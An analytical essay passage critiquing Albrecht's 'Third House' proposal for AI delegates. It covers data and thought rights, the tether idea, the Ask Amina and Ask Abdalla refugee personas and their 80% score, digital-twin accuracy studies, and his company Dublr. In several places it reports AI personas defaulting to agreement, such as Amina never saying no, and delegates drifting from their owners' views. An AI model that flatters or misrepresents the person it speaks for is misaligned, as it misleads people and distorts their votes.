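Albrecht wants any real AI governance to rest on two rights. One is access to data, which he compares to a Freedom of Information Act for the individual. A citizen should be able to find out what data the government and its partners hold about her, how they use it and what decisions they use AI to make about her. He would like her to see this in perhaps three simple visualizations rather than a giant spreadsheet. Parts of this right already exist. EU data protection law lets people request the data that most public bodies hold about them, and the US Privacy Act of 1974 gives Americans access to many federal records. Albrecht's version would mainly add a presentation that ordinary people might look at, possibly in an app.

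The other right is freedom of thought. Albrecht starts from free speech, which people need to deliberate. Governments need that deliberation to make policies that meet people's needs. If a government acts on what software infers people are thinking, part of the deliberation happens without anyone speaking, so free speech no longer protects it. Albrecht therefore thinks people should be able to say, "That's not what I'm thinking," and would like updated constitutions to guarantee this. Human rights treaties already protect freedom of thought, but Ahmed Shaheed, the UN special rapporteur quoted in Albrecht's article, called it "largely unexplored" in legal frameworks.

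Albrecht describes this as a right to correct an inference, which would be hard to use. An agency could give a traveler a high risk score without telling her that its software had classified her as nervous, so she wouldn't know there was an inference to correct. It would be simpler to forbid officials to act on inferred emotions at all. The AI Act already bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but it has no general ban at borders.

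Existing parliaments could pass either version, and existing courts could enforce it. The Third House would need the right too, because a digital citizen is itself software that infers what someone thinks and acts on it.

### Goals and means

In a 2020 article, König and Wenzelburger distinguish between choosing a society's goals and choosing the means to reach them. A learning algorithm needs a clear measure of success and many similar past cases. A tax office looking for fraud has both, because its past audits show who cheated. Abortion law offers neither, because citizens disagree about what a good outcome would be. Even a widely shared goal, such as less crime, can conflict with others, such as civil liberties. König and Wenzelburger conclude that algorithms can help officials choose policy instruments but should play no part in setting goals, because citizens have to form their political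 will themselves.

This is a serious problem for a chamber in which agents decide what is right and wrong. Albrecht could answer that digital citizens would get their goals from real people, and that the chamber would combine these goals instead of optimizing a single measure. The objection would still apply whenever an agent had to extend its owner's views to something she had never considered. But König and Wenzelburger also give Albrecht some support by acknowledging that, even after politicians have set the goal, whoever builds an algorithm has to decide what to optimize and what counts as acceptable performance. Those are value choices too, and legislators may never see them.

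*Rewiring Democracy* (2025), by Schneier and Sanders, sets out a more modest program for AI in democracy. It surveys how AI could change campaigning, lawmaking, administration and legal judgment, largely within existing institutions. Schneier and Sanders describe democracy as "an information system that translates individual preferences into group policy decisions". In a May 2026 review excerpted on Schneier on Security, the legal scholar Robert Diab objects that this view underplays constitutional limits, public reasoning, political equality and "institutional friction".

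Diab's objection applies even more strongly to the Third House, since Albrecht counts the slowness of parliaments as a defect. That slowness gives opponents time to find mistakes. Robodebt went through Cabinet very quickly, and a few more months of scrutiny might have saved the government a lot of money.

### The tether

In 2026, Albrecht told the Ralph Bunche Institute about several problems with his idea. A government could consult AI stand-ins for the public, announce that they had agreed and impose its policy. He calls this tyrannical and insists that authority has to come from the person, and that inferring their preference does not confer it. Agents that debate among themselves could also drift away from the people they represent, and people could stop thinking about politics because their agents were doing it for them.

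Albrecht's main answer is the tether, the link that keeps a digital citizen answerable to a real one. He notes that voters already delegate to a representative who deliberates with others. A digital citizen might even be easier to control, since it would answer to one person instead of hundreds of thousands. He adds that the tether must be conscious and under the person's control, or it could become a chain. That risk grows once devices under the skin can send information into the brain as well as collect it. The two rights are supposed to prevent the tether from becoming a chain.

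It's hard to see how the tether would work in a busy legislature, though. Suppose a woman tells her agent that she values privacy and wants the welfare agency to catch fraud. The Third House then considers letting the agency search claimants' bank records. Her instructions conflict, and she has never thought about how to weigh them. If the agent guesses, it is inferring a preference, which by Albrecht's own principle carries no authority. If it asks, the chamber has to wait for her and millions of others. At 20 proposals a day and three minutes each, she would spend an hour a day on this, and the Third House would lose the speed that was a main reason for creating it.

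The Third House could confine itself to a few general principles, which people might have time to consider, but it would then be doing what parliaments do, at roughly the same pace. The faster it works, the less closely its decisions can be tied to people's considered views, and Albrecht's replies don't resolve this.

Drift is difficult for a related reason, because deliberation is supposed to change minds. If an agent switches sides in response to a good argument, its owner still hasn't heard the argument or been convinced by it, though she might well have found it convincing. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Under these standards, officials can trace a summary back to what people said, and those people can contest the summary. Albrecht's two rights would help with both if people used them.

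Albrecht hopes that handing over routine political work will leave people more time for conversations about values, and compares it to using a tractor instead of plowing by hand. But a citizen who no longer follows politics can't easily tell whether her agent has represented her well, whereas a farmer can see whether the tractor has plowed the field. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* describes research by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro on a deeper problem, losing the ability to know whether a political opinion is your own. If AI had shaped the citizen's views, she could check every vote, sincerely approve and still not be in control.

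Albrecht wrote in 2025 that AI agents should augment direct participation, not replace it. The Third House could apply this principle by counting an agent's vote only after its owner had read the proposal and confirmed the choice. Turnout would probably be very low, but the votes counted would have some authority.

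## Reception, and the first trials of digital representatives

Three people endorsed Albrecht's book for the publisher. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a Columbia professor who used to run UN peacekeeping, calls Albrecht one of the first thinkers to offer "a practical response" to the way technology redistributes power. Rahaf Harfoush, a digital anthropologist and member of France's National Digital Council, calls the Third House "a beacon for maintaining democratic integrity". Bellantoni, of the Open Government Partnership, praises the book's "concrete and daring solutions". Publishers solicit such endorsements and choose which to print, and Guéhenno works at a school where Albrecht also teaches. The proposal is daring, but it doesn't give its legislature a voting rule, so "practical" and "concrete" seem the wrong words for it.

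Most of Albrecht's interviewers were sympathetic too, and several had ties to him. Wang was a student at the Columbia school where Albrecht teaches. John Cabot University interviewed him as a successful graduate. Eli Karetny, who hosted the Ralph Bunche Institute podcast at the City University of New York, called his ideas "mind-blowing stuff". New Books Network carries the same episode. The hosts of Age of AI, a podcast on technology and politics, also devoted an episode, *AI and the Future of Citizenship*, to the book.

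Albrecht's interviewers were friendly, but they asked good questions. Wang asked at what point nudging becomes coercion, and Albrecht replied that nobody can stop AI from nudging, which doesn't answer the question. Karetny asked how to keep a "mysterious programmer" from adjusting people's digital doubles to suit the state, the way X adjusts its feed to suit its profits. Albrecht welcomed regulation but moved on to the danger of people becoming dumber without explaining who would control the software.

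Alexis Crews gave the most openly skeptical response, at the Carnegie Council panel. She was "not quite sold", and asked how the plan would represent communities whose languages the models hadn't learned. Albrecht answered that AI translates quickly between languages, so it could bring in Spanish speakers when a deliberation is in English. But Crews was asking about much smaller languages, and in a paper the year before, Albrecht had made an exception for local and Indigenous languages with little text to train on.

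Searches in December 2026 turned up no independent review of the book, and no citation of it on the preprint server arXiv.

### Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla

Albrecht's ideas reached a wider audience through an experiment with two personas, AI characters built to answer as a typical member of a group would. Albrecht (2025) tested them in *Does the United Nations need agents?* Ask Amina simulates a middle-aged refugee from Darfur who lives in the Metche camp in Chad. Ask Abdalla simulates a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the Sudanese paramilitary group that refugees like Amina are fleeing. Albrecht hoped that aid workers could question Amina when they couldn't reach real refugees, and that mediators could practice on Abdalla before a real negotiation. Abdalla began in a class Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has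 Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025).

The personas appear as talking video avatars, made with HeyGen software, which uses OpenAI's language models. These models may contain little information about one camp in Chad, so the project added a library. When someone asks Amina a question, the system finds the most relevant passages, and the model uses them to write an answer in the voice of a woman of Amina's age and circumstances. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

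Albrecht's main addition was to have software assemble the library. An "anthropologist agent" supplied by Novapersonas collected dozens of surveys and reports and about as many cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and diaspora forums. A human anthropologist would learn much of this by spending time in the camp, but the agent relied on what others had already recorded. Albrecht notes that internet access is scarce in the region, particularly in Darfur, where fighters have deliberately destroyed the telecommunications network. Material from nearby towns and the diaspora fills some of the gap, so Amina may sound more like someone in the diaspora than a woman in Metche.

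Albrecht judged Abdalla's answers by reading them, without scoring them. In the practice negotiation, Abdalla first insists on military escorts for aid convoys. One answer later, he calls it "pragmatic" to have community representatives monitor the aid without soldiers, because this "fosters local trust". Albrecht sees the "tactical pragmatism" typical of armed groups in these answers. They also sound like a language model trained to be helpful, and Albrecht had no transcripts of real RSF negotiations to compare them with. A mediator who practiced on Abdalla could be badly unprepared for a commander who refused.

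The same doubt applies to a short conversation between the two personas about what would make life better in the region. Albrecht found "surprising points of agreement" between them on education, safety and international support. But disagreement would have been more surprising, because the same kind of model wrote both sides and each persona received the other's remarks with an invitation to respond.

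### Sixteen out of twenty

Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four documents about refugees in Chad that he had kept out of its library. He marked an answer correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees, and Amina got 16 right, or 80%.

This is less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the questions in the appendix can be answered yes or no, and for ten of those the usual answer was yes.

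| Type of question | Questions | Amina matched | Always saying yes would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, usual answer yes | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Yes or no, usual answer no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple choice or open | 8 | 8 | n/a |

On the yes-or-no questions, a program that always said yes would have scored ten, compared with Amina's eight. Amina said yes ten times, said she did not know twice, and never said no. Her yes answers included both questions whose usual answer was no: whether the refugee had received an education, which 77% of the women had not, and whether her children had been in school in 2023, before they fled.

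Some of the eight other questions were easy to get right. Asked which of four hazards it had met on the way to Chad, Amina named three and received the point. Seven of the twenty questions also cover the same three facts: most refugees are women and children, most children are out of school, and most families depend on food aid. Asked about the first, Amina answered that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children. A real refugee would be more likely to say yes and point to the people nearby. Amina seems to have been summarizing reports about refugees, which is useful but different from answering as a refugee would.

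Some of the answers scored as errors may not have been mistakes. Seven of the twenty questions came from surveys dated 2021, before the war that drove Amina's real counterparts out of Sudan. Amina missed three of those seven, but only one of the other thirteen. One miss was on a question about anemia. Amina replied that it had no diagnosis, and many real refugees who had never had a blood test might have said the same.

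Albrecht acknowledges that the sample is small, that a persona may answer differently when asked the same question again, and that he can't know what the training data for OpenAI's models contained about these refugees. But three weeks after the workshop that introduced the personas, he wrote in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025) that the questions were "not included in her training data". His paper shows only that the four documents weren't in the library.

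### The workshop and the press

Albrecht presented both personas at a workshop in New York in May 2025. The speakers listed in United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* came mostly from UN agencies, the aid world, the US military and Meta, and the university stressed that taking part didn't mean endorsing the technology. None is listed as representing a refugee organization. Albrecht's paper strongly recommends that refugee-led groups from Darfur should be able to approve or change a persona like Amina, but it doesn't report that any had done so.

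Albrecht reported the participants' objections candidly. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones could tell their own stories. Others worried that talking to software would reinforce aid workers' biases, or that the personas might "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Participants liked one use, letting staff test their own assumptions before meeting refugees.

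He replied that personas should prepare people for direct contact with refugees, not replace it. He also argued that if aid organizations waited, commercial companies would develop the technology without them. The first reply gives personas a narrower role than his paper does. In the paper, he writes that personas can sometimes be used instead of older methods, for example where a survey would be too dangerous, because a persona's answers may be better than no data.

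That argument is attractive because the alternative to Amina in a war zone may be a guess by someone in Geneva. But if a place is too dangerous for a survey, nobody can check the persona there either, and the library is likely to be thin or out of date. An official who has just had a fluent conversation with Amina may not realize that her own judgment is still a guess, and may be less careful than an official who knows she has no data. Albrecht recognizes that more data can do more harm when people use it irresponsibly.

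He also points out that surveys have problems of their own. Interpreters are often untrained, and refugees may tell aid workers whatever seems most likely to get them help. This is true, but he scored Amina partly against such surveys. If refugees' answers are unreliable, matching them doesn't show that Amina reflects what refugees really think.

Press coverage began in July, when 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* described a chat with Amina, who appeared as a woman in a blue blazer and reported "hanging in there, yeah". The article predicted controversy because the UN considers dehumanization a major problem for refugees. According to *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, another reporter got an error message when trying to register on the website. 404 Media's headline slightly overstated the UN's role, since the personas came from a research center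 connected to the UN and no UN agency had adopted them.

Albrecht told 404 Media that nobody was offering the UN a solution and that the project was only "playing around with the concept". A forum thread with the same title as the article, *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, also quotes him as saying that you have to go on a date with someone to find out you don't like them. One commenter there called the project a dumb idea and a waste of UN funds. Albrecht's reply is reasonable for a pilot with 20 questions, but it understates his ambitions. The paper calls personas "a potential game changer" and suggests adding them to software that forecasts where displaced people will go.

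### From typical refugees to particular people

Even a perfect score for Amina would be weak evidence about the Third House, because a digital citizen has to represent one person. In one of the surveys behind the test, 58% of respondents had borrowed money. An agent that said yes on behalf of a woman who had never borrowed would misrepresent her but still get a point from Albrecht. Real people fail this test because they aren't typical in every respect. Going by the survey percentages, a real refugee picked at random would match the usual answer on fewer than eight of the ten yes-or-no questions about the refugee's own life.

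A better test would build an agent for each of many people, ask agent and person the same new questions, and compare each pair of answers. Stanford researchers did this with more than 1,000 people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024). They interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the transcript to a language model. On a standard social survey, the agents gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. Brodsky, in *Meet your AI twin*, reports that the agents match their originals with "uncanny precision", which sounds more dramatic than the study's own numbers.

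It makes sense to allow for people's inconsistency when judging a research tool, but in a vote the raw figure matters. A copy that answers about three questions in ten differently from the person it represents would be an alarming delegate.

Later results were worse. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui, Merlau and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their AI copies in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Detailed personal data helped the copies capture differences between people, but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answer. The copies did better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate, so in a legislature they would represent some citizens better than others. Models have improved a great deal since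 these studies, so the scores may well have too, but a better model still needs information about the person it represents.

Businesses are already buying digital replicas of people. CVS Health, the American pharmacy company, consulted "agentic twins" of 400,000 people to learn how to get people to take their medicine, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). The twins came from Simile, a startup that investors value at $2 billion and that wants to model everyone on earth. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) reports that Simile claims 85% to 99% accuracy, but notes that the figures are the company's own.

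Whether agents produce the right result in a vote depends on the direction of their errors as well as the number. Suppose 55 people out of 100 oppose letting a welfare agency search claimants' bank records, and the other 45 support it. If a fifth of the opponents, 11 people, have agents that wrongly report support, and all the other agents are correct, the agents are 89% accurate, but opposition falls to 44 and the measure passes. If a fifth of the supporters, 9 people, also have agents that report the wrong view, accuracy drops to 80%, but opposition rises to 53 and the measure fails, as the majority wanted.

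This makes it worrying that Amina never said no. Language models often agree with whoever is talking to them. If digital citizens did this with proposals, the Third House would approve things its citizens opposed. Twelve questions to one persona can't establish such a tendency, but they give a good reason to test for it before counting any agent's vote.

### Dublr

Albrecht is now trying to build part of the Third House himself. He is co-founder and chief executive of Dublr. He told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the company is working on "the first iteration" of the chamber's infrastructure. It had just started when he spoke at the Carnegie Council in April 2026. Less than a year earlier, he had warned aid organizations about leaving the technology to commercial companies.

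Dublr uses polls, demographic data and academic research to build synthetic samples, which are sets of AI-generated respondents meant to match the views of a real population. Albrecht says the company checks how closely the samples match real people's preferences, although he gave no results on the podcast. He doesn't expect a perfect match, because people keep having new ideas that existing data can't capture. The intended users include community organizers, nonprofits, humanitarian groups, and local and state governments.

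A synthetic sample is quite different from the individual digital citizens Albrecht described to Wang in 2025. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes a similar scheme to Albrecht's, with an AI delegate for every citizen. The artificial respondents in a synthetic sample don't represent particular people, so a woman who disagrees with the sample has no agent to correct and can't tell whether any of the respondents was supposed to resemble her.

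The change makes the technical problem easier because errors in a sample can cancel out, as they did in the vote that came out at 53. A sample can therefore be useful even if it predicts individuals very poorly. In a chamber of digital citizens, the same errors would mean that 20 people out of 100 had agents voting against their wishes, even though the total was about right. Good results from Dublr would thus be evidence for a new kind of opinion poll, but only weak evidence that the Third House could work.

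Albrecht responds to the loss of individual control by connecting each sample to representatives of the real community. He told the Carnegie Council panel that citizens should be able to "own those synthetic samples and what they say and don't say". He considers this the most interesting part of the project, and it comes from the same concern as the tether. But it brings back human representatives, whom he expects AI to put out of work eventually, and raises the usual questions about who chooses them and whom they answer to.

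It also gives him a conflict of interest. In the book, a digital citizen answers to the citizen, but Dublr's customer is the government that buys a synthetic sample, not the people in the population. If a city liked the answer it got from a sample and neighborhood representatives then said the sample was wrong, Dublr would have to choose between its client and the people it claims to represent. Albrecht could address this in a contract, for instance by letting the representatives withdraw a sample or publish their objections, but he hasn't described any such arrangement in his public talks.
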